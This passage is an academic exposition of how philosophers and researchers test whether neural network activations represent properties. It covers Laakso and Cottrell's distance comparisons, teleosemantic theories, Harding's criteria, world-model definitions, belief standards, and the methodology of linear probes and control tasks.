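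Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, answered that one can ignore the axes and compare distances. Suppose that network A has two hidden units and network B has three, and that a researcher shows both networks the same three colour samples. These activations are invented:

| Sample | Activation in A | Activation in B |
|---|---|---|
| red | (1, 1) | (1, 2, 9) |
| purple | (4, 1) | (4, 8, 15) |
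| blue | (4, 5) | (12, 12, 7) |

No unit in A behaves like any unit in B. But the researcher can measure the distance between two samples within each network by squaring the differences, adding them up and taking the square root. From red to purple this gives √(3² + 0²) = 3 in A and √(3² + 6² + 6²) = 9 in B. The other pairs work the same way:

| Pair | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
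| red and purple | 3 | 9 |
| purple and blue | 4 | 12 |
| red and blue | 5 | 15 |

Every distance in B is three times the corresponding distance in A, so the correlation between the two columns is 1, the highest possible value. Scaling all the distances in a network equally does not change the correlation, and moving, rotating or reflecting the points does not change the distances. The researcher still needs to know which sample produced which point. Exchanging purple and blue in network A leaves the triangle unchanged, but the distances in the table become 5, 4 and 3, and their correlation with B's falls to −1.

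Laakso and Cottrell trained networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They then compared the networks using the distances between hidden activations for all 196,251 pairs of samples. For networks with three to ten hidden units that received the samples in the same numerical code, the average correlation between one network's distances and another's was 0.934. The hidden-activation distances correlated only weakly with the distances between inputs, at about 0.2 to 0.3, so the networks had not simply copied the layout of their inputs.

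Laakso and Cottrell also encoded the samples differently for different networks, and compared these codes to the senses of different species. The evidence here is weaker. Three of the four codes led to hidden activations that correlated above 0.8, but these codes were already similar, and two of them correlated at nearly 1 before any training. The fourth code gave each sample only a serial number, in order of colour. In the second experiment, networks trained on a version of this code correlated at only about 0.3 with networks trained on measurements of light, which Laakso and Cottrell thought was most likely due to shorter training.

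They published a fuller study in 2000, ranking the pairs of samples from closest to most distant and comparing the rankings across networks. According to Shea's *Empirical Lessons for Philosophical Theories of Mental Content* (2003), all the trained networks with at least three hidden units arranged the colours similarly. Churchland called the work a decisive answer to Fodor and Lepore. He now held that a point gets its content from its position relative to other points that have content, and from its causal relations to things outside the network.

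Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that Churchland had confused neural space, whose axes are neurons, with semantic space, whose axes are properties that someone attributes to things. In their example, one person thinks of rocks only in terms of hardness, colour and weight, while another agrees on all three but also believes that rocks are more alive than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, but Fodor and Lepore doubted that the two have similar concepts of a rock. They also asked why causal relations to dogs could not give the concept of a dog its content, if causal relations to red things do this for the dimension of redness. The concept's position in a space would then be unnecessary.

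Shea thinks the first objection is misdirected because it depends on treating each hidden unit as a semantic dimension. In his theory, the vehicles of content are clusters of activations, which networks of different sizes can share. A match in distances is then good evidence that two networks trained on the same samples have the same contents, but sameness of content doesn't require it, since two networks could form the same clusters and place them differently.

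Laakso and Cottrell showed that networks of different sizes can be compared, which Fodor and Lepore had made seem impossible. It is less clear what this shows about content. All their networks learned the same five colour categories from the same samples, which probably explains much of the agreement. The method also needs a researcher to match each point with the sample that caused it. The distances alone don't connect any point with a colour in the world, so Churchland needed the causal relations as well.

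The method is still used, and modern scores for comparing networks often rely on the same idea. Townsend (2023) extended it to evaluate Churchland's account alongside its rivals. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues warn that similar distances do not establish that two systems work by the same mechanism.

### Shared models and tools

In the 1980s, a researcher who wanted to study a network usually had to build one. For *Adaptive Networks as a Model for Human Speech Development*, Tenorio, Tom and Schwartz rebuilt NETtalk's structure so they could study it. In 2013, Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google released word2vec, a program that learns a vector for each word by predicting which words occur near each other. They also released trained vectors for about three million words and phrases, so anyone could repeat Elman's kind of analysis on a realistic vocabulary without training anything.

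Word vectors also made directions a popular subject. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives a point near "queen", as if one direction stood for gender. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the usual test excludes those three starting words as answers, and without that rule the nearest word is often "king". A word's vector is also the same in every sentence, as is its embedding in a language model.

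In 2018, developers began to publish the weights of whole language models, including Google's BERT and later OpenAI's GPT-2, so researchers could study activations that reflect context. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on any sentence and record every activation. Different groups can also study exactly the same network, so they can check each other's results or try other methods. When a developer keeps the weights private, outsiders can usually study only what the model writes.

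Some developers also publish checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. In 2023 the research group EleutherAI released Pythia, a family of models with 154 checkpoints each, all trained on public text in the same order. Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1988), in *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks*, had done something similar on a small scale by repeating a cluster analysis as a network learned an artificial grammar. Researchers can use checkpoints to test the vector grounding theory by checking when a state appeared and whether the model's predictions improved at the same time. This timing is evidence, but not proof, of why training kept the state.

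Software libraries removed much of the remaining work. In TransformerLens, which appeared in 2022, a researcher attaches a short function, called a hook, to a chosen place in the model. When the computation reaches that place, the hook can save the activation or replace it before the model continues. Either operation takes a few lines of code.

Researchers also need labels for the text. Elman knew the category of every word because he had written the program that produced the sentences. For ordinary English, researchers can use collections such as the Penn Treebank, in which linguists have marked the grammatical structure of a large body of text. With these labels and recorded activations, they can train a probe, a small classifier that uses the activations to predict a property such as whether the subject is plural.

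Researchers can also build a training set to answer a particular question, as Hinton did when he left four facts out of training. Millière and Buckner describe a 2025 experiment by Ahuja and colleagues in which models learned only from text where subjects stand next to their verbs. The models still made verbs agree with subjects many words away. The models could not have memorised these cases, because the training text contained none.

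Neuroscientists have far less access to the brain than researchers have to an artificial network. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and electrodes record at most a few thousand of them at once. Each point in a brain scan combines the activity of a great many neurons, and the signal varies even when the person sees the same picture again. Taking part in an experiment also changes the brain, and nobody can restore its earlier state. In an artificial network, a researcher can record every activation, change a single number, and run the same sentence again with everything else unchanged.

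Results from networks do not automatically apply to brains, however. Hinton described backpropagation as quite unlike anything known to occur in the brain. Complete access also does not make a large model easy to interpret. Hinton could print all the weights from the 24 input units representing people in one diagram, but current models have billions of weights, so researchers have to choose which activations to examine and which properties to look for.

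## Turning theories of content into tests

A researcher who has picked an activation and a property still needs a criterion for whether the activation represents the property. Philosophers have proposed such criteria since the 1980s, mostly with animals in mind. In the 2020s, several of them rewrote these criteria as conditions that anyone with access to a network's activations can check.

### The frog, the fly and the bee

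The simplest theory of content is that a state represents whatever it carries information about. Smoke carries information about fire because learning that there is smoke reduces uncertainty about whether there is a fire. Fred Dretske built a theory of knowledge and meaning on this idea in 1981.

Suppose a frog has a nerve cell that fires when something small and dark flies past, which makes the frog snap. The object is usually a fly, so the cell carries information about flies. Occasionally it is a bee, and the frog gets stung. Intuitively, the cell misrepresented the bee as a fly. But the cell fires for both, so it correlates even better with "fly or bee" than with "fly". If its content is whatever it correlates with best, its content is "fly or bee", and firing at the bee was correct. The same reasoning turns any other mistake into a correct response. More data won't help, since every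 bee that sets off the cell is further evidence for the wider content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

Dretske first tried to explain error by looking only at the period in which an animal learns to use a state. On this account, the state's content is whatever it carries information about during that period, and later responses to other things are errors. Critics answered that a state learned in response to flies would also have been set off by a bee, if one had flown past during learning. Dretske later appealed to functions. On this view, a state represents flies if learning gave it control over behaviour because it indicated flies.

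Ruth Millikan instead based the state's content on what uses the state. Snapping serves its function of feeding the frog only when there is food to catch, so on her theory the state represents food, and a frog that snaps at a bee has misrepresented it. Karen Neander based the content on what the detector has the function of responding to, which is closer to "small, dark and moving". On her theory, the frog has represented the bee correctly, even though it isn't food. All three theories are teleosemantic, but they disagree about which responses are errors.

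In a 2018 book, Nicholas Shea bases his theory of content on task functions, which are outcomes that a system produces reliably and that selection or learning has stabilised. On his account, a state has content when its relation to something in the world helps to explain how the system achieves such an outcome. By 2021 there was some agreement on the main elements of a theory of content. A summary from Oxford University Press (2021) lists internal states that stand in useful relations to the environment, processing that relies on those relations, and the functions this serves for the organism.

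### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) turned this recipe into a procedure for language models. By her three criteria, a pattern of activations represents a property if it carries information about the property, if the system uses that information to perform its task, and if an activation could in principle misrepresent the property. She offers the criteria as building blocks that supporters of different theories can adapt, not as a new theory or as strictly necessary and sufficient conditions.

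To apply them, a researcher cuts the network in two at some layer. The upstream part turns an input into an activation, and the downstream part turns that activation into an output. In a transformer, the cut might fall after the tenth layer, with the residual stream at one token as the activation and everything above it as the downstream part. The researcher also needs a task, meaning a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is.

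Information is the easiest criterion to test. A probe reads an activation and gives a probability to each possible label, such as "singular" and "plural". Suppose that half the test sentences have singular subjects. Before looking at an activation, one is then uncertain about the label by exactly 1 bit. Mutual information is the amount by which the activations reduce that uncertainty:

I(label; activation) = H(label) − H(label | activation)

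A probe's average loss, the penalty for putting probability on the wrong label, can't be lower than the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation is known. If the probe's loss on new sentences is 0.2 bits, the activations must carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits about grammatical number. A high loss doesn't show that the information is missing, because another probe might find it.

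Harding insists that the vehicle here is the whole pattern of activations across many inputs. A single activation carries no information in isolation, just as a message means nothing without a code. How much we can learn about number from one activation therefore depends on having a way to decode it, which a successful probe provides.

To test the other two criteria, a researcher has to edit the activation. Harding defines four conditions on such an edit, all in terms of what it does to the predictions of probes:

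| Condition | What the edit must do |
|---|---|
| Ablate | Make every suitable probe for the property less certain |
| Control | Leave the predictions of probes for other properties almost unchanged |
| Modify | Move the predictions for the property closer to a set of probabilities chosen by the researcher |
| Correct | The same as modify, with the true label as the target |

An edit that tests whether the system uses information must meet the ablate and control conditions. If the edit makes the output worse, the system uses that information. An edit that tests whether an activation misrepresents a property must meet the correct and control conditions. If the edit makes the output better, the activation misrepresented the property.

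### Subject-verb agreement as a test case

In Harding's example, BERT fills the blank in "The man with the children ___ at us." It correctly gives "waves" a higher probability than "wave", although the plural "children" comes right before the blank. One explanation is that BERT's activations represent whether the subject is singular or plural.

Suppose that a probe reads an activation from this sentence and gives "singular" a probability of 0.9. Its uncertainty is the entropy of that prediction:

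−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.47 bits

The researcher then edits the activation so that the same probe gives "singular" only 0.55:

−(0.55 × log₂ 0.55 + 0.45 × log₂ 0.45) ≈ 0.99 bits

The maximum for two labels is 1 bit, so the probe now gives "singular" and "plural" nearly equal probabilities. If BERT uses information about the subject's grammatical number to choose the verb, the gap between the probabilities of "waves" and "wave" must shrink considerably. "Waves" can still be the more probable verb, because the probe still slightly favours "singular". If the verb probabilities don't change, either the downstream part of the model doesn't use the information or it reads it in a way the probe doesn't imitate.

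A change in the verb isn't conclusive, however, because BERT also has to identify "man" rather than "children" as the subject. The activation may carry that grammatical analysis as well, and a careless edit could damage it, which would also make the two verbs about equally likely. For the control condition, the researcher trains another probe to read the grammatical analysis and checks that the edit does not change its predictions.

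Suppose that BERT gets a similar sentence wrong and prefers "wave". The activation may misrepresent the subject's number, perhaps because of "children", or it may represent the number correctly and the later layers may mishandle it. If the probes give "plural" a probability of 0.9, the first explanation looks likely. To test it, the researcher makes a correct edit that raises the probability of "singular" from 0.1 to 0.8. Harding measures the distance from the truth with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in this case equals log₂(1/p), where p is the probability of the true label. The edit reduces it from 3.32 bits to 0.32. If "waves" then becomes more probable relative to "wave" and the control condition holds, the misrepresentation caused the wrong verb. If nothing changes, the error probably has another cause.

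The same procedure applies to errors that are harder to guess. Harding imagines that BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher suspects BERT treats "waltzes" as a verb. If the suspicion is correct, shifting the probes' predictions from "verb" to "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

Harding's definitions of use and misrepresentation conflict when applied to the same input. When an activation wrongly encodes "plural", an ablate edit weakens the incorrect signal, so the output will probably improve. Under the definition of use, that improvement means the network is not using the information for that sentence, although it plainly is. It is therefore sensible to test for use on sentences where the activation encodes the number correctly, and to look for misrepresentation on sentences where it does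 not.

Nobody can fully meet the conditions, because they cover every probe that could plausibly stand in for the way the downstream part reads the activation, and Harding leaves open which probes those are. In practice, a researcher trains several probes and checks each one. The researcher also can't control for every other property, so they pick the ones that appear in competing explanations. When two properties nearly always occur together, it may be impossible to change one without the other, and Harding accepts that there may then be no fact about which one the network represents. Representation becomes a matter of degree on her account, which she counts as an advantage.

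### When a matching structure counts

In Shea's theory, a structural correspondence can connect a state with the world, just as a correlation can. For example, a map represents a city partly because distances on the map correspond to distances on the ground.

Such matches are easy to find. The books on a shelf, ordered by weight, correspond to the kings of England, ordered by reign, as long as there are as many books as kings, but the books don't represent the kings. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, argues that a match grounds content only if the system exploits it in a way that explains the system's success at some task. He quotes a summary by Lee and Calder that makes this requirement testable, because it says that how well the system does must depend on how closely its inner structure resembles the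 outer one. For example, the more distorted a map is, the worse the navigation that relies on it should be.

Place cells in the rat's brain are the standard example. Each one is most active in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring places tend to be strongly connected. In several models of how rats plan a route, the brain runs this network while the animal is not moving and uses the connections to find the shortest path to a goal. If those models are right, the rat exploits the match between connections and distances. Without some use of this kind, the match would not help the rat, even though neuroscientists could observe it.

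Researchers have found that language models' activations match several outside structures, including the similarities among colours and the order of historical events. Williams gives two ways such a match could exist without the model representing that structure. It could be a coincidence, since there are so many possible matches. Or the activations could match some other structure that resembles the one the researcher has in mind. For example, people use the words "red" and "orange" in similar ways, so a model whose activations matched the use of colour words would also match the similarities among the colours to some extent. The match with word use might be all that explains the model's success.

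The second possibility is hard to exclude for a text-only model, because all its tasks seem to be about text. Williams considers it a real empirical possibility that such models represent things in the world, but only if they have tasks at which success depends on the world. One candidate seems to be answering questions about which of two towns is further north, since the right answer depends on where the towns are, whatever people usually write about them.

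### More than one vehicle, more than one format

Exploitation also depends on what operations a network can carry out. A representation's format is the way its vehicles are organised. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani contrast a photo with a written description in *Frames of Discovery and the Format of Cognitive Representation*. Mallory argues in *Formats of representation in large language models* that researchers should stop looking for a single vehicle or format in a language model, because a model probably contains several of each.

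A vehicle of content can be a direction in activation space or a relation between two activations. An attention head takes the dot product of vectors computed from two tokens, and the result determines how much information passes from one to the other. The head therefore acts on the relation between the two vectors, which can carry content that neither vector has alone. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress the text so far into a single vector and have no operation that compares the embeddings of different words. The relations also exist in those networks, but the networks don't use them.

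The formats differ too. The number that a vocabulary assigns to a token is nominal, because tokens 4,000 and 4,001 need have nothing in common. Other vehicles are analogue, meaning that their structure mirrors some structure in the world, as the height of the liquid in a thermometer mirrors the temperature. Mallory calls a representation structural only when the system also computes with those relations. The philosopher Corey Maley replies that analogue and structural representation are one kind, and that a photograph just has more dimensions than a thermometer. Mallory accepts Maley's separate point that the mirroring can hold even when two vehicles stand for the same thing, but keeps the distinction. It seems worth keeping for testing, because one can find a mirrored structure in recorded activations but must examine the network's operations to learn whether it uses that structure.

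If Mallory is right, a negative result may not show that the content is absent, because a probe that reads one activation at a time would miss any content in the relation between two of them.

### What a "world model" has to be

Researchers often say that a network has a "world model" when its activations match the situation its input describes. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "World Model"?, try to give this phrase an exact meaning. Their illustration is a robot vacuum cleaner. The world w is a living room. A camera turns it into an image, α(w), and the first part of the network turns the image into an activation, f₁(α(w)). The candidate world model is the robot's position on a floor plan. There are two ways to get that position. One can work it out from the room itself, by a function φ, or read it off the activation, by a function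 g. The network contains the world model if both give the same answer:

g(f₁(α(w))) = φ(w)

Both functions must be simple; g might be linear, for example. Otherwise g could compute the result itself, and we would learn little about the network from the equation. The definition concerns the network's internal states, not its performance. A program could predict every tic-tac-toe position perfectly from a lookup table, but Li and his co-authors see no point in saying it has a model of the game.

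This definition still admits trivial cases, so they add further conditions. A world model is *learned* only if an equally simple function could not recover it from the raw input. It is *emergent* only if an equally simple function could not recover it from the output, since a network trained to report the robot's position must compute that position. It is *causal* if it determines some aspect of what the network does. Their example is a network that OpenAI researchers trained in 2017 to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One neuron tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When the researchers fixed it at one value, the network wrote positive text, and at another value, negative text. The neuron did not determine each next character, so this world model is causal but incomplete.

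The "learned" condition is the most valuable addition, because neither Harding's criteria nor the demand for exploitation includes it. Counts of how often words occur near each other already contain a rough linear map of geography and history. Li and colleagues therefore caution that finding places and dates in a language model's activations does not yet show that the network "learned" them. They make the same point about the 1980 reconstruction result that Piantadosi and Hill cited as grounds for optimism, since a long enough stretch of input already contains the whole system's structure and the network may only have passed it on.

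This matters less for the grounding question than it seems to. A simple function may also be able to pick out flies from the light reaching a frog's eye, but the frog's fly detector would still be about flies. The condition tests whether the network did any processing to obtain the information, and a network might represent something without much processing.

### Four conditions for belief

A state that represents the grammatical number of a subject is a small component. Knowing whether a model has something like beliefs would be more useful, because one could then compare what it writes with what it represents as true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions for a belief-like state, each of which is a matter of degree.

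*Accuracy* requires that the state be mostly right on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Otherwise, true beliefs could not explain why the model does well. The test has to use settled facts, but many other properties, such as "true and easy to check online", coincide with truth on those facts. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a probe that separated true statements from false ones with over 80% accuracy. Its training data contained no negations. When they added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy dropped to between 40% and 60%, so the probe had found something other than truth.

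*Coherence* requires that the state treat equivalent sentences alike and opposite ones as opposites. A model that strongly believes the cup is to the right of the dog should believe equally strongly that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers can test this without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent believer gives "even" and "odd" probabilities that add up to 1. Coherence alone is too weak a test, since a state that tracks what most Westerners believe can be roughly as coherent as one that tracks what is true.

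*Uniformity* requires that the same way of reading the state work for every subject, from cities to arithmetic. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is there for the researcher's benefit. A model that tracked truth in a piecemeal way would still have beliefs in some sense, but nobody could read them in a new domain. They also report some weak evidence against uniformity from a 2023 study by Marks and Tegmark, in which the direction for truth seemed to differ between plain and negated statements about cities.

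*Use* requires the model to rely on the state as a believer relies on beliefs. In a hypothetical example, a person who wants to stay dry in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model recommends the umbrella at first, but recommends the newspaper after a researcher pushes its activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. That would be evidence of use, because the advice got worse in a way that fits the edited belief.

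This last condition is much harder to test for a belief than it was for the verb. English grammar determines exactly how "waves" should change when the number changes, but a belief's effect on behaviour depends on what else the model is doing. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that an honest speaker and a liar both do better with true beliefs but behave quite differently. Their account has no separate condition for misrepresentation, because a state that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly.

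In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) examine informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of content and argue that language models meet key conditions of each. They still judge the evidence on whether the models have minds to be inconclusive, because having a mind would also require stable dispositions to act.

### Would a causal explanation do as well?

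One can describe the agreement experiment without mentioning content. Some quantity inside BERT is high after singular subjects, and when it is high, "waves" becomes more probable. The quantity is a causal mediator between input and output. It isn't obvious what one adds by saying that it represents the subject's number.

John Krakauer and William Ramsey press this objection against neuroscience. According to Sprevak and Fallon's *Intro to the Symposium*, Krakauer and Ramsey hold that explanations in terms of causal mediators bring the same benefits as explanations in terms of neural representations, and that the standard of evidence should rise and depend, for example, on how higher-level operations "consume" the state. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation* draws a similarly sceptical conclusion about neurons but accepts cognitive representations at higher levels of analysis.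 Ramsey has made the complaint about artificial networks too. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes his remark that the representational theory of mind is turning into a theory of whatever is "causally relevant to the processing".

Yetman agrees that machine learning uses the word "representation" too freely, but thinks that representations explain something that a list of causes does not. He borrows Shea's example of a squirrel that reaches a bird feeder whatever obstacles people put in its way. An account of the squirrel's nerve cells would differ for every route, while a single account covers all the routes if the squirrel represents the feeder and the layout of the garden. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise argue that questions about representation are best explored in connection with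 generalisation and prediction.

The agreement case shows how this could make a practical difference. If the quantity in BERT represents the number of the subject, the edit that changes the verb should also make "themselves" more likely than "himself" later in the sentence. The statement that the quantity raises the probability of "waves" predicts nothing about pronouns. A critic can widen that statement to cover pronouns after seeing the result, but the reason to test pronouns came from the claim about content.

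Frances Egan, a philosopher of cognitive science, takes a position between the two. According to Mace and Roskies in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, Egan accepts that the brain transforms vehicles but regards talk of their content as a "gloss" that helps researchers without describing anything real. *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* replies that in certain circumstances content is part of the causal explanation. The misrepresentation criterion seems to be the strongest support for that reply. A researcher can learn from a purely causal description of BERT what the model did with a sentence, but not that one activation was wrong or that correcting it would repair the verb. Someone who wants to fix the model needs to know both.

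### Is it the same notion of representation?

Sprevak and Fallon report that Nina Poth and Annika Schuster find AI's concept of representation fundamentally different from cognitive science's with respect to semantic content, the possibility of misrepresentation, and use. If so, philosophers who test networks against theories of animal minds are testing for something other than what engineers mean by "representation". *The Concept of Representation in ML*, a 2026 conference paper, documents that as models become more capable, people in machine learning start to use the word as if it meant a mental representation.

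Harding grants that people in machine learning use the word "representation" loosely, but observes that some of their explanations need the stricter notion. Saying that BERT mistook "waltzes" for a verb implies that it got something wrong, and an activation that merely lies between input and output can't be wrong. Harding leaves open the possibility that no network has representations in this sense, which would make all such explanations false. The objection is therefore a reason to test each claim separately, but not to expect the tests to fail.

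In *Ambiguity in the Concept of Representation*, Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa defend the loose usage of "representation", at least in neuroscience. They argue that nobody knows yet which properties of the brain will explain cognition, so it would be premature to exclude simple detectors by definition. That seems a reasonable policy for choosing what to study, but it is less helpful to a reader who wants to know what a particular paper has found.

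### Where the standard of correctness comes from

Every test in this family compares an activation with a right answer chosen by the researcher. For example, the word "scissors" is grammatically plural even when there is only one pair. Suppose a model correctly writes "The scissors are on the table" about a single pair, and a probe reads "plural" from the activation. The state is right if it represents grammatical number, but wrong if it represents whether there is more than one object. The activation and the output are the same in both cases, just as the frog's snap is the same whether its detector represents food or small dark things.

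Harding's test decides between them only relative to a chosen task, because the task sets the standard for judging the output. If the task is to write grammatical English, an edit that moved the activation towards "singular" would make the output worse, because the model would write "is". By her definition, there was then no misrepresentation to correct. If the task were to count objects, the same edit might improve the result.

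Yetman ties representation to reliable behaviour, whether or not the behaviour succeeds. In his example, someone who holds a map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time, but it would be odd to deny that this person has a map. Tying representation to reliability avoids that denial, but makes it harder to say which states are errors.

Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, respond by making the dependence explicit. Their auditor must declare the intended meanings, test cases and tolerances before measuring, and every verdict holds only relative to that declaration. They admit that a good score may show only that the system conforms to the meanings the analyst assigned. Declaring the standard does not remove this objection, but it lets others repeat the audit with a different one.

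Teleosemantic theories suggest that training could supply a standard that no researcher chose. Harding notes that the tasks of artificial systems are easier to specify than those of animals, because developers write down what they train a network to do. But pre-training and fine-tuning have different objectives, and people then use chatbots for tasks that neither objective specifies. It is also hard to get evidence of why training kept a mechanism. Quigley and Maynard tried their audit on an agent in a small grid world and on a set of ready-made word vectors. In both cases they found evidence that the mechanism they had picked out contributes to present performance, but they could not certify that training had kept it for that reason.

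## Decoding properties from activations with probes

A researcher can test Harding's information criterion with only recorded activations, labels and a probe. Alain and Bengio (2016) gave probes their name in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared them to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They trained each probe separately from the network so that the probe could not change the activations it measured.

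### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model's activations carry the grammatical number of a sentence's subject. The work goes in this order:

1. Choose the property and the place to look for it, such as the residual stream at the subject's last token after the tenth layer.
2. Label several thousand sentences as singular or plural, with about half of each.
3. Run the sentences through the model, leaving its weights alone, and save the activation from each.
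4. Train a simple classifier to predict the label from the activation, using only some of the sentences.
5. Test the classifier on the rest. The test nouns should be new, or the classifier could succeed by memorising that "keys" is plural.
6. Compare the result with baselines, such as always guessing the commoner label, or training the same classifier on an untrained copy of the model.

The usual classifier is linear. It takes the dot product of the activation x with a direction w, adds a constant b, and squeezes the result into a probability:

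P(plural) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

In the invented example of "keys" and "key", the dot products were 2.0 and −1.0. With b = −0.5, the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.82 for "keys" and 0.18 for "key". Training adjusts w and b to bring the probe's probabilities closer to the labels.

Alain and Bengio trained linear probes to predict a photograph's category from the activations at every stage of ResNet-50, an image classifier. A probe on the raw pixels was wrong 99% of the time. The error was 94% after the first block of layers and fell almost steadily to 31% after the last. The network had not been directly trained to make its middle layers readable by a linear classifier.

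### From a probe's loss to bits of information

The earlier example, in which a loss of 0.2 bits on a balanced yes-or-no property showed at least 0.8 bits of information, relies on a bound that comes from splitting the loss in two. Let p be the true probabilities of the labels given an activation, and q the probabilities that the probe gives. Then, on average,

loss = H(label | activation) + KL(p ‖ q)

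The first part is the uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect reader of the activations. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones, and it can't be negative. The loss is therefore at least as large as the remaining uncertainty, which gives the bound:

I(label; activation) = H(label) − H(label | activation) ≥ H(label) − loss

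A worse probe can only understate the information in activations, because its loss is higher. Suppose a probe cannot tell apart a group of activations, 90% of which come from plural subjects. If the probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9, its average loss is 0.47 bits. An overcautious probe that gives 0.6 has a loss of 0.80 bits, and an overconfident one that gives 0.99 has a loss of 0.68 bits.

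The loss must come from sentences outside the training set, because a probe can memorise the training sentences and bring its loss on them close to zero. Most software calculates loss with natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits.

### Why information alone is too cheap

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) derived this bound for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, then questioned whether the quantity was worth measuring. A model computes its activations only from the sentence. Processing can lose information about a property but can't add any, so the activations can't hold more information about the sentence's syntax than the sentence does. If no two sentences produce the same activations, which is very likely with such long lists of numbers, one could in principle recover the sentence from its activations, so the two hold exactly the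 same information.

By this measure, BERT adds no information to the text. An untrained network would do equally well if it gave every sentence a different representation. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that with a perfect probe, we would learn only about the language, not the model.

Alain and Bengio illustrated the difficulty with a photograph of a lion. The image file printed as rows of digits contains at least as much information as the picture, but a person would recognize the danger quickly only from the picture. This distinction helps make sense of their ResNet-50 results. Later layers can't contain more information about a photograph than earlier ones, but they represent its category in a form that a linear classifier can read.

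Pimentel and colleagues also measured how much multilingual BERT adds over a simple baseline, fastText, which has one fixed vector for each word. In English, a word's part of speech was uncertain by 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT's activations reduced this to 0.23 bits, and a probe on fastText reduced it to 0.39. Seeing the rest of the sentence therefore removed only 0.16 more bits, or about 4% of the total. For grammatical relations, such as whether a noun is a subject or an object, BERT's largest lead was 12%, in English. On parts of speech, BERT did better than fastText in five of eleven languages and slightly worse in the other six, though perfect probes could never have scored it worse. The probes had failed to extract some of the information, so the experiment was partly measuring how hard the information was to extract. Pimentel and colleagues recommended that researchers study this ease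 of extraction directly, but they did not define it.

### Untrained networks and random labels

One way to check whether a high score depends on the model's training is to repeat the experiment on a network with random weights. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) did this with recurrent networks. The probes predicted each word's part of speech and its "supertag", one of 1,327 labels for how a word combines with its neighbours. The untrained network scored within 3 percentage points of the best trained one on parts of speech, and within 8 on supertags.

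Zhang and Bowman suspected that their probes were memorising. An untrained network's activations still contain information about the nearby words, in scrambled form, so a probe with enough examples can learn which combinations of words go with which tag. When they cut the probes' training data to 1%, probes on the untrained network did worse than those on every trained network, and worse than a rule that gives each word its most frequent tag. In a separate test, probes identified nearby words best from the activations of untrained networks. Training had apparently made the activations less informative about nearby words and more informative about grammar.

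The same seems to hold for transformers. In *Morphosyntactic probing of multilingual BERT models* (2023), probes on randomly initialised models were more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but far less accurate than probes on trained models. Perturbing the input sentences changed the accuracy of the probes on randomly initialised models by less than one point, which suggests that these probes relied on the identity of the word.

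The second baseline keeps the trained network and replaces the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, which it kept wherever it appeared. "Cat" might always be an adverb. No grammatical knowledge helps with this control task, so a probe has to memorise the label of each word. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. These are some of their results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018:

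| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task. But the large one could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo. Dropout, the most popular way of constraining probes at the time, did not reliably help.

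Selectivity can also reverse a conclusion about which layer of a model best represents a property. Linear probes predicted parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but selectivity was higher for the second layer (31.4) than for the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the word itself is easier to identify from the first layer, which helps a probe that memorises.

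There are good objections to control tasks. Pimentel and colleagues point out that the ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so maximising selectivity means choosing probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74% on a control task, even though other tests suggested that the probe learned little by itself. If the activations identify the word, they already contain most of the information a control task requires.

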